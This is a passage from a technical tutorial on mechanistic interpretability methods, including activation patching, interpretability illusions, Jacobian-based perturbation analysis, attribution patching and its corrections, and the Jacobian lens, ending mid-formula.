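With a matched pair, an experimenter can patch in either direction. Corrupting puts a value from the corrupted input into the clean run to test whether the original value was necessary for the answer. Restoring puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to bring the answer back. Researchers often call these noising and denoising, even when no random noise is involved.

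Suppose two units, A and B, feed an output C. Both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows the results of patching A alone, which are the same as those of patching B alone.

| Connection | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both units (AND) | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C needs either unit (OR) | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

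If an effect requires both unit A and unit B (an AND connection), restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. When either unit is enough (an OR connection), corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still intact. An experiment that only restores units, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss both A and B.

Restoring a late component can also bring back the answer while every earlier component stays corrupted. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the next position, where a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Corrupting the head in an otherwise clean run disrupts the answer, which shows that the head matters too.

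In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show more generally that a component's patching effect includes interaction effects, which depend on the states of other components. In the AND example, restoring A or B alone has an effect of 0, but restoring both has an effect of 1, all of it from the interaction. In the GPT-2 sentence circuit, patching either missed components that matter only in combination with others or overstated their importance. Ranking components by their individual effects can therefore miss such combinations.

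### States the network never reaches by itself

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they added noise. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

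Patching with values from real inputs does not always avoid the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

The signal travels through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. We then patch activations from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h1 and h2.

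1. The source state is (5, 0, 5) and the state to be changed is (1, 0, 1). Their values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2. The whole difference comes from h1.
2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The difference in h1 has now spilled into h2.
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output matches the source input exactly, as if v carried the signal. But h3 still has its old value, and the change came through h2, which is never active in an ordinary run.

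Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the intended effect. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, each meant to carry the order of the two names in the sentence task. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components cannot read. This removal is exact for the MLP, because its 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, they approximated it using what the name movers read.

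| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, unreadable part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, unreadable part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect in the test, while the residual direction kept almost all of it. Patching the residual direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, so exceeding the effect of the full patch is not by itself a sign of an illusion.

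### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity varies in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction can faithfully represent a feature and still include an unreadable part. For example, when they apply the test to h3 in the small network by removing the unreadable part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, although h3 plainly carries the signal.

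This example depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output returns to 5. But then the misleading direction v also passes the test, because its readable part points the same way as h3's. We therefore can't judge from the small network how well the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one. A moderate loss in the test is still weak evidence.

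Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2 percent of predictions a failure to find anything, since their own direction in the residual stream changed 70 percent. They warn that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing it by 46.7 percent would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift for one component even though it rarely changes the answer.

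Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, which would also explain why patching the whole MLP has so little effect. They think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP where such directions exist. Their best evidence is that when they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights cannot contain a learned signal, so successfully patching a trained direction is poor evidence that the network uses it.

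In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Another criticism, from Wu and colleagues, is that such a direction may only reproduce one known answer. They argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. This criticism does not apply to the sentence task, where the test used new names, objects and sentence templates.

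### Divergent states in later work

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly push a network's states outside their natural distribution. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r, which includes the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from its centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In real models, Grant and colleagues compared natural states with those produced by adding average differences, by distributed alignment search, and by sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state from a list of learned features. All three methods moved the states further from the natural distribution than sampling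 variation would explain.

They also built a small network in which adding a direction produces the expected answer through a mechanism that natural states don't use. Its class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and its class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state makes the network output "A", but only by activating a hidden unit that is inactive for all four natural states. Using the mean of the two class A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is no safer, because it activates none of the hidden units and the network would not classify it as A.

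Such a change can also go unnoticed if the network is tested in only one context. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives the answer "A" when a context signal is low, but the unrelated answer "C" when the signal is 0.9, a level that would not normally produce "C".

Divergence is sometimes harmless. A change that no later computation depends on does not affect the output, and Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. An unnatural state may be acceptable for showing that a direction can control the output, but not for showing that the model normally uses it. As a partial remedy, they train the patching method to keep patched states close to natural ones with the same feature values. In a Llama-based model, this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, though they caution that smaller divergence does not rule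 out hidden pathways.

One attempt to detect the problem, the software library *reward-lens* (2026), measures how far a patched state lies from the average natural state, relative to natural variation. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. This test cannot distinguish a real mechanism from a hidden pathway, since both can have large effects. The distance also grows with the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical natural state lies about 28 from the average, so a threshold needs calibrating on natural states.

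*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Patching, noise and added directions moved the state about equally far from normal at both positions, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effects, though states equally far from normal may be unnatural in different ways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a more direct approach by planting known hidden pathways in real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so the experimenters know which interventions are misleading and can score detection methods against them.

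### Controls

The simplest control replaces a value with itself, which must leave the output unchanged. This check catches programming errors that would otherwise look like effects. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) ran it before patching between two versions of a prompt.

A second comparison uses random components. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 percent, compared with about 6 percent for five random heads. The contrast was much smaller in the grammar study, where mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88 percent for the selected units and 5.82 percent for random units. Without the comparison to random units, most of that 7.88 percent drop might have looked specific to grammar.

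The equivalent control for an added direction is to add several random directions of the same length, one at a time. If they have similar effects, the size of the disturbance may explain the result. But changes of equal length may not be equally natural, and later layers may barely respond to a random direction. Patching in states from unrelated inputs is a useful further control, because those states contain patterns the network actually produces. If an unrelated donor changes the output as much as the matched one, the patch has not isolated the intended difference.

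Matching perturbation sizes rules out only one explanation. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) examines how the choice of target tokens can make layers look specialized when they are not. Equalizing perturbation sizes across subject areas left the pooled effect positive in all three models, so this control alone would not have revealed the problem.

Experimenters should also try changes of several sizes, because the response is proportional to the change only within a limited range. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. An effect that appears only with changes that large may depend on states the network never reaches. An effect that grows steadily from small changes is easier to connect to the network's normal operation.

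Finally, the experiment needs prompts that were not used to choose the site or train the direction. New names may not be enough if every sentence follows the same template, so the templates should change too. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfitted when its training data contained only a few names.

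## How small perturbations spread, grow and fade

When a change to a network's state is small enough, doubling the change doubles the response. Within this range, a researcher can use derivatives to predict the effects of many interventions without running each one.

### The product of Jacobians

Let each layer l turn the state h(l) into h(l+1), and suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ(k) to the state h(k). The next state then changes by approximately J(k) δ(k). Here J(k) is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i of the new state changes as unit j of the old state changes. The following layer multiplies this response by its own Jacobian, and so on. The response in a later state h(m) is therefore

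δ(m) ≈ J(m−1) ⋯ J(k+1) J(k) δ(k)

with the matrix on the right acting first. The same rule holds for the time steps of a recurrent network. In the earlier one-unit example, every Jacobian is the number 0.5, which is why the one-time kick halved at each step.

The Jacobians depend on the reference run because a nonlinear layer has different slopes at different states, so a perturbation that grows on one input may shrink on another. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a matrix R, the Jacobian of that result. The identity matrix carries every perturbation forward unchanged, and R adds the change that the perturbation causes in the layer's result.

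Researchers can evaluate the product from either end. A forward product starts with one perturbation and multiplies it by one Jacobian after another. This gives the response at every later site, but a different perturbation needs a new calculation. A backward pass starts with one output y, such as the logit difference. If a(l) is the gradient of y with respect to h(l), the chain rule gives

a(l) = J(l)ᵀ a(l+1)

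where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of y to every earlier site, and the predicted effect of any small perturbation is then a(k) · δ(k). Mathematicians call these gradients adjoint sensitivities. The forward product is the cheaper way to see where one known change goes, and the backward pass is the cheaper way to search a large network for sites that affect one output.

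### Growth before decay

Take all the perturbations of length 1, which form a sphere. A product of Jacobians stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the singular values of the product are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the greatest growth that any small perturbation can undergo between the two sites. Over n steps, the finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

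λᵢ = (1/n) ln σᵢ

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. A positive exponent means growth and a negative one means decay. Small differences matter over many steps: if two exponents differ by 0.1, the corresponding perturbations differ in size by a factor of about 22,000 after 100 steps. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit as n grows without end, which a single pass through a fixed number of layers does not have.

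When a system applies the same matrix at every step, the eigenvalues determine what happens to a perturbation in the long run. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves. If all eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, every perturbation eventually dies out, but it may grow a great deal first if the matrix is non-normal, because a perturbation along one direction can then add to the component along another. Perturbations cannot grow this way under a normal matrix, which has perpendicular eigenvectors, because its largest singular value equals the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue.

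For example, a two-unit network might have a Jacobian with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9) at every step. Each unit then keeps 90 percent of its own perturbation per step, and the first unit also receives twice the perturbation of the second. Both eigenvalues are 0.9. The table shows how the first unit responds to a change of 1 in either unit.

| Changed at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
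|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Second unit | 2.00 | 3.60 | 6.56 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 5.40 | 0.57 |

A change in the first unit decays from the start. A change of 1 in the second unit changes the first by 2n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ after n steps. This effect grows at first because of the factor n, peaks at about 7.75 at steps 9 and 10, and then fades as the power of 0.9 shrinks faster than n grows. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is about +0.20 over 10 steps and −0.01 over 50, and it approaches ln 0.9, or about −0.11, as the number of steps increases. A backward pass from the first unit at step 10 would give a sensitivity of 0.35 to the first unit's starting value and 7.75 to the second's, so it would show the temporary growth, which the eigenvalues don't show.

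### Jacobians of trained language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) recorded the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and computed the Jacobian of every layer. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, which means that the layers rotate perturbations as well as stretching or shrinking them.

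One measure of non-normality compares the input directions that a layer amplifies most with the output directions it maps them to. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. Much of this rise comes from the identity part of the Jacobian, because late layers change the residual stream relatively little. With the identity removed, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so the layers' own computations are non-normal throughout.

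Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. Llama's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436 out of a possible 4,096, but the effective rank of the product of all 32 layers was only 6.7. For Gemma's full product, it was 5.9. For OLMo's, it was about 326 before training and between 42 and 56 afterwards, depending on the calculation, so the narrowing is largely learned.

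To find the cause of the narrowing, they split each averaged Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remaining non-normal part. Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank of Llama's full Jacobian product from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The other two models responded similarly. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's rank to 216, so the narrowing depends on the learned arrangement of that part.

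Fernando and Guitchounts show that a few directions dominate Llama's response to a random small perturbation. They also conclude from the effective rank that only about seven of its 4,096 input directions survive to the end. This is too strong, because effective rank measures how unequal the singular values are, not how many directions get through. If one singular value is 100 and a thousand others are 1, the effective rank is only about 2.5, even though a thousand directions pass through without shrinking.

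A more serious limit is that the Jacobians come from single-token contexts. Fernando and Guitchounts took each last-token vector from a full passage but ran it through a copy of the layer by itself. Attention then has only one position to read from, so its weight there is always 1. The calculation therefore leaves out how perturbations spread between positions and every effect of changing attention weights. Multiplying averaged Jacobians can also hide differences between inputs. The narrow funnel is a property of these isolated layers, and it could be wider or narrower in full contexts.

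Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2024 study by Storm and colleagues that computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents for small fully connected networks. The largest exponents formed ridges along the decision boundaries, where a slight change in input can change the network's answer. Training moved the exponents toward zero, where perturbations keep their size.

### Patches as sources in Transformer Field Theory

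The linear rule is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small changes, and real patches are often large. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested how far the rule holds in GPT-2 models. They borrow their framework from physics, treating the residual stream as a field over depth and token position. A patch is a local source that adds a disturbance to the field at one point:

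∂R/∂t = F(R) + J

Here R is the residual stream, t is depth treated as continuous, F is what the layers add, and J is the source (above, J was a Jacobian).

The response at any later point is the source multiplied by a Green function, which physicists use to describe how a system responds to a push at a single point. In a transformer, the Green function from one site to another is the matrix of derivatives between them, a block of the Jacobian product. The adjoint sensitivities come from a corresponding equation that runs backward from the output. The mathematics is the same as in the linear rule, and Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez present attribution patching as one case of it. A full set of Green functions for GPT-2 small and a prompt of 100 tokens would have about 850 billion entries, so they computed only selected blocks.

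Their prompts were lists of capital cities ending in "The capital of Spain is", and the output was the logit difference between "Madrid" and "London". To test linearity, they added a vector of varying size in a fixed direction to the residual stream at the final token, after layer 7, and compared the response with a straight line fitted near zero. To test superposition, they added two such vectors at once and compared the response with the sum of the separate responses. In both tests, the error stayed mostly below 20 percent over the range they tested. At other sites, predictions from the gradient were sometimes close and sometimes badly wrong.

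In a third test, they checked whether the response at a middle layer is enough to reproduce the response at later layers. They computed the disturbance that a source produced at the middle layer, added it to a fresh reference run at the same layer, and compared the later layers of the two runs. Adding the complete response would reproduce the later layers exactly for a disturbance of any size, since the residual stream at all positions is the whole state. Their linear version adds only the first-order response, so any mismatch comes from nonlinearity before the middle layer. The mismatch was smallest for sources of intermediate size and rose for large ones. They report it only as a curve from one source site, with no summary number.

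Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also tried larger, more natural changes. For 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", they took the difference between the two residual streams at the final token and added it to the first run. When they did this after layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), the gradient predicted the effect well, and the patch moved the second country's capital toward the top of the model's ranking. Only one layer remains after that point for nonlinear effects to build up. Patches in early layers had little effect.

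The evidence therefore covers one family of small models and one kind of factual prompt. Two other parts of the theory are still proposals. One would start with a desired change in behavior and find the patch that produces it. The other would use responses measured in a small model to suggest where to patch a larger one.

### Attribution patching

As described earlier, attribution patching multiplies a component's gradient by the planned change. If the component has the value n in the reference run and n′ on the other input, the estimate is

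(n′ − n) · ∂y/∂n

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for all components at once, which avoids many separate runs in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a 1,024-token prompt.

The estimates can be far from the measured effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its attribution scores for connections explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects and were too large by about a factor of two overall. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the method misses important components.

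The first is saturation. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to its query or key, the vectors that determine the weights, has almost no effect. Suppose two positions compete and one scores 8 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowers the higher score by 10 reduces that weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a drop of only 0.003.

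The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, it gives −4.95, and the estimated total falls to 0.05, making the component look a tenth as important as it is.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for queries and keys, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To reduce cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that opposing paths no longer cancel in every estimate. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer. In Pythia-12B, the attention fix found most of the missed attention components on a prompt about cities and countries. Blocking layers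 improved the estimates for a few badly underestimated neurons, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

Researchers use estimates of each component's effect to decide which components to patch first. Patching reveals which estimates were too high, but a component whose effect was underestimated may rank too low to be patched. To check for such components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate an upper limit on the effects they could have missed.

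### Correcting for curvature

AtP\* corrects for nonlinearity at the attention weights, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network. For a patch δ = n′ − n,

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The curvature of the network as a whole was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based on the component alone cannot work.

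One more backward pass gives the second-order term without building the Hessian H. Zhang and Wang compare the size of this term with the original estimate to flag unreliable components. In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its measured effect on the sentence task but 27th by attribution patching. This comparison flagged the head, and adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

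For large patches the second-order term can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into small steps and correct each one. Integrated gradients follows the same path but averages only first derivatives. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
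|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The corrections work well in the first two rows and poorly in the others. In Pythia, a single second-order step more than doubled the error. Integrated gradients still had an error of 18.8 percent there with about 40 steps. This is odd, because when only one component changes along the path, adding steps should bring the estimate closer and closer to the measured effect. Some of the error probably comes from something else, such as a mismatch between how the study computed the gradients and how it measured the effects.

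*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its backward pass treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on 100 prompts from the sentence task, this raised the correlation with measured effects from 0.006 to 0.956. However, because the method holds attention weights constant, it cannot attribute any effect to queries or keys, which act only by changing those weights.

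Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a given prompt. They patched a sample of components with large and small estimates, took the median error, and added it to the estimates they had not checked. They used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because when they took the median error from the largest estimates alone, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

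Errors also recur across prompts. On factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent, but on the sentence task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52 percent. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore still needs some exact patches on new prompts.

### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

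Researchers often use these estimates to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough for a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described earlier, to compare methods for doing so. The formula for how much of the logit difference a circuit C preserves is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference between the two answers. The performance ratio, the score on which Matryoshka attribution did well, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so that overshooting counts as an error and 0 is best.

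The table gives the distance for methods that rank connections. The integrated-gradients version comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) and here averages gradients at five points between the two inputs.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
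| Measured effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark, although plain attribution patching often matched them. Measured effects did best in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because this method is slow, and, as noted earlier, individual effects need not add up. The comparison does not include AtP\*.

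*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods and got a performance ratio of 2.43 on GPT-2's sentence task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 1.20 for attribution patching. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data, and also changed how it selected the rest. Its distances were among the best on most tasks, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

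A method designed to find good circuits can give worse estimates of the effects of single components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which changes the gradient through attention to approximate the effect of removing several components together. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of individual components in GPT-2's sentence task, the error was 54.7 percent, three times that of ordinary attribution patching.

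## Averaging propagated effects across contexts: the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian computed on one prompt predicts the effects of small changes only for that prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, which averages such Jacobians over many texts. This gives a general map from an internal state to the words that the state tends to make a model produce, now or later. They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models.

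### From an internal state to a list of words

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian of the final state at each position t′ with respect to h(ℓ, t), for every t′ from t onward.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer.
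3. Take a state h from a new prompt and multiply it by J_ℓ.
4. Apply the model's usual last steps to get a score for every token, and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where E is the average, norm is the model's final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which holds one row for each token. Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the residual stream, but afterwards each reading needs only one matrix multiplication per layer.

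Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and gives a direction in the state space at layer ℓ, called the token's lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector and the state. This is gradient times input with an averaged gradient, so the lens also extrapolates from the effect of small changes to the effect of the whole state.

The Jacobian for a single prompt measures a representation's effects in that context, which may differ from its general effects. For example, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the model's representation of a spider may mainly raise the score of "8". The representation has many other uses in unrelated texts, but across them it tends to make the word "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across contexts to separate this general tendency from the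 representation's use in any one context.

Averaging also discards information. A change that raises a word's score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another has an average effect of 0, while a change that raises the score by 1 in both has an average effect of 1, even though its effect in each context is smaller. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out a similar loss across positions, since one matrix replaces sensitivities that differ between pairs of positions.

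Two older methods also turn internal states into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, which amounts to treating J_ℓ as the identity. The tuned lens uses a linear map plus a constant, trained to predict the model's output from the state. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six sets of prompts that require a known but unspoken intermediate step, and the Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably on every set. On a question about the colour of a planet, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token and the Jacobian lens was the worst, so a lens can predict the output well and still be poor at revealing the steps before it.

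### Swapping and suppressing lens vectors

A word in the readout is a hypothesis about what the model is computing, and testing it requires an intervention. To swap a source word s for a target word t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate

c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the state's coordinates along the two vectors, and σ exchanges them. A state with coordinates 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" gets 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant", and everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Suppression instead removes the state's component along a lens vector.

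On the prompt about legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6", so later layers must have used the new animal to work out the number. Making the model say "ant" would prove little, because a lens vector raises its own word's score by construction. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the answer implied by the new word the model's top prediction in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

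The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case swapping the animals would work only because it also swapped the numbers. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If the animal swap worked through a hidden answer component, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found this control persuasive in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. He also repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the separation may not be equally clear in every model.

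A second control starts from directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states over prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts to get a direction. They split each direction into a part that up to 25 lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The reconstructed part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance.

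| What they swapped, over 90 two-step questions | Implied answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Part built from lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their reference values | 6% |

The last row is like a direct effect because it measures the remainder's influence with the lens coordinates held fixed. Most of that influence disappears, so most of the remainder's effect must pass through the lens coordinates.

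In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so only the swap could show which ones depended on it. The pattern held across eight passages.

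Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking the model's answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, picking the odd one out and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarizing, analogies, open trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

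They interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. Part of it may instead be a difference between choosing an answer and producing one, because the tasks on which performance held up either supply the answer or offer a few fixed options. The school mathematics results are evidence against that as the whole explanation, because performance held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing the steps requires producing more text. Suppressing ten vectors at once may also create states the network never reaches by itself. However, the same suppression changed most predictions on ordinary text far less than it changed answers to two-step questions, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

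### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what makes a direction stand out in the averaged matrix. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian in context c from a state to the final state τ tokens later, and let v be a direction of length 1. They define three quantities:

a(v) = E_c,τ ‖K(c, τ) v‖

ρ_τ(v) = E_c ‖E_τ K(c, τ) v‖ / a(v)

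ρ_c(v) = ‖E_c,τ K(c, τ) v‖ / E_c ‖E_τ K(c, τ) v‖

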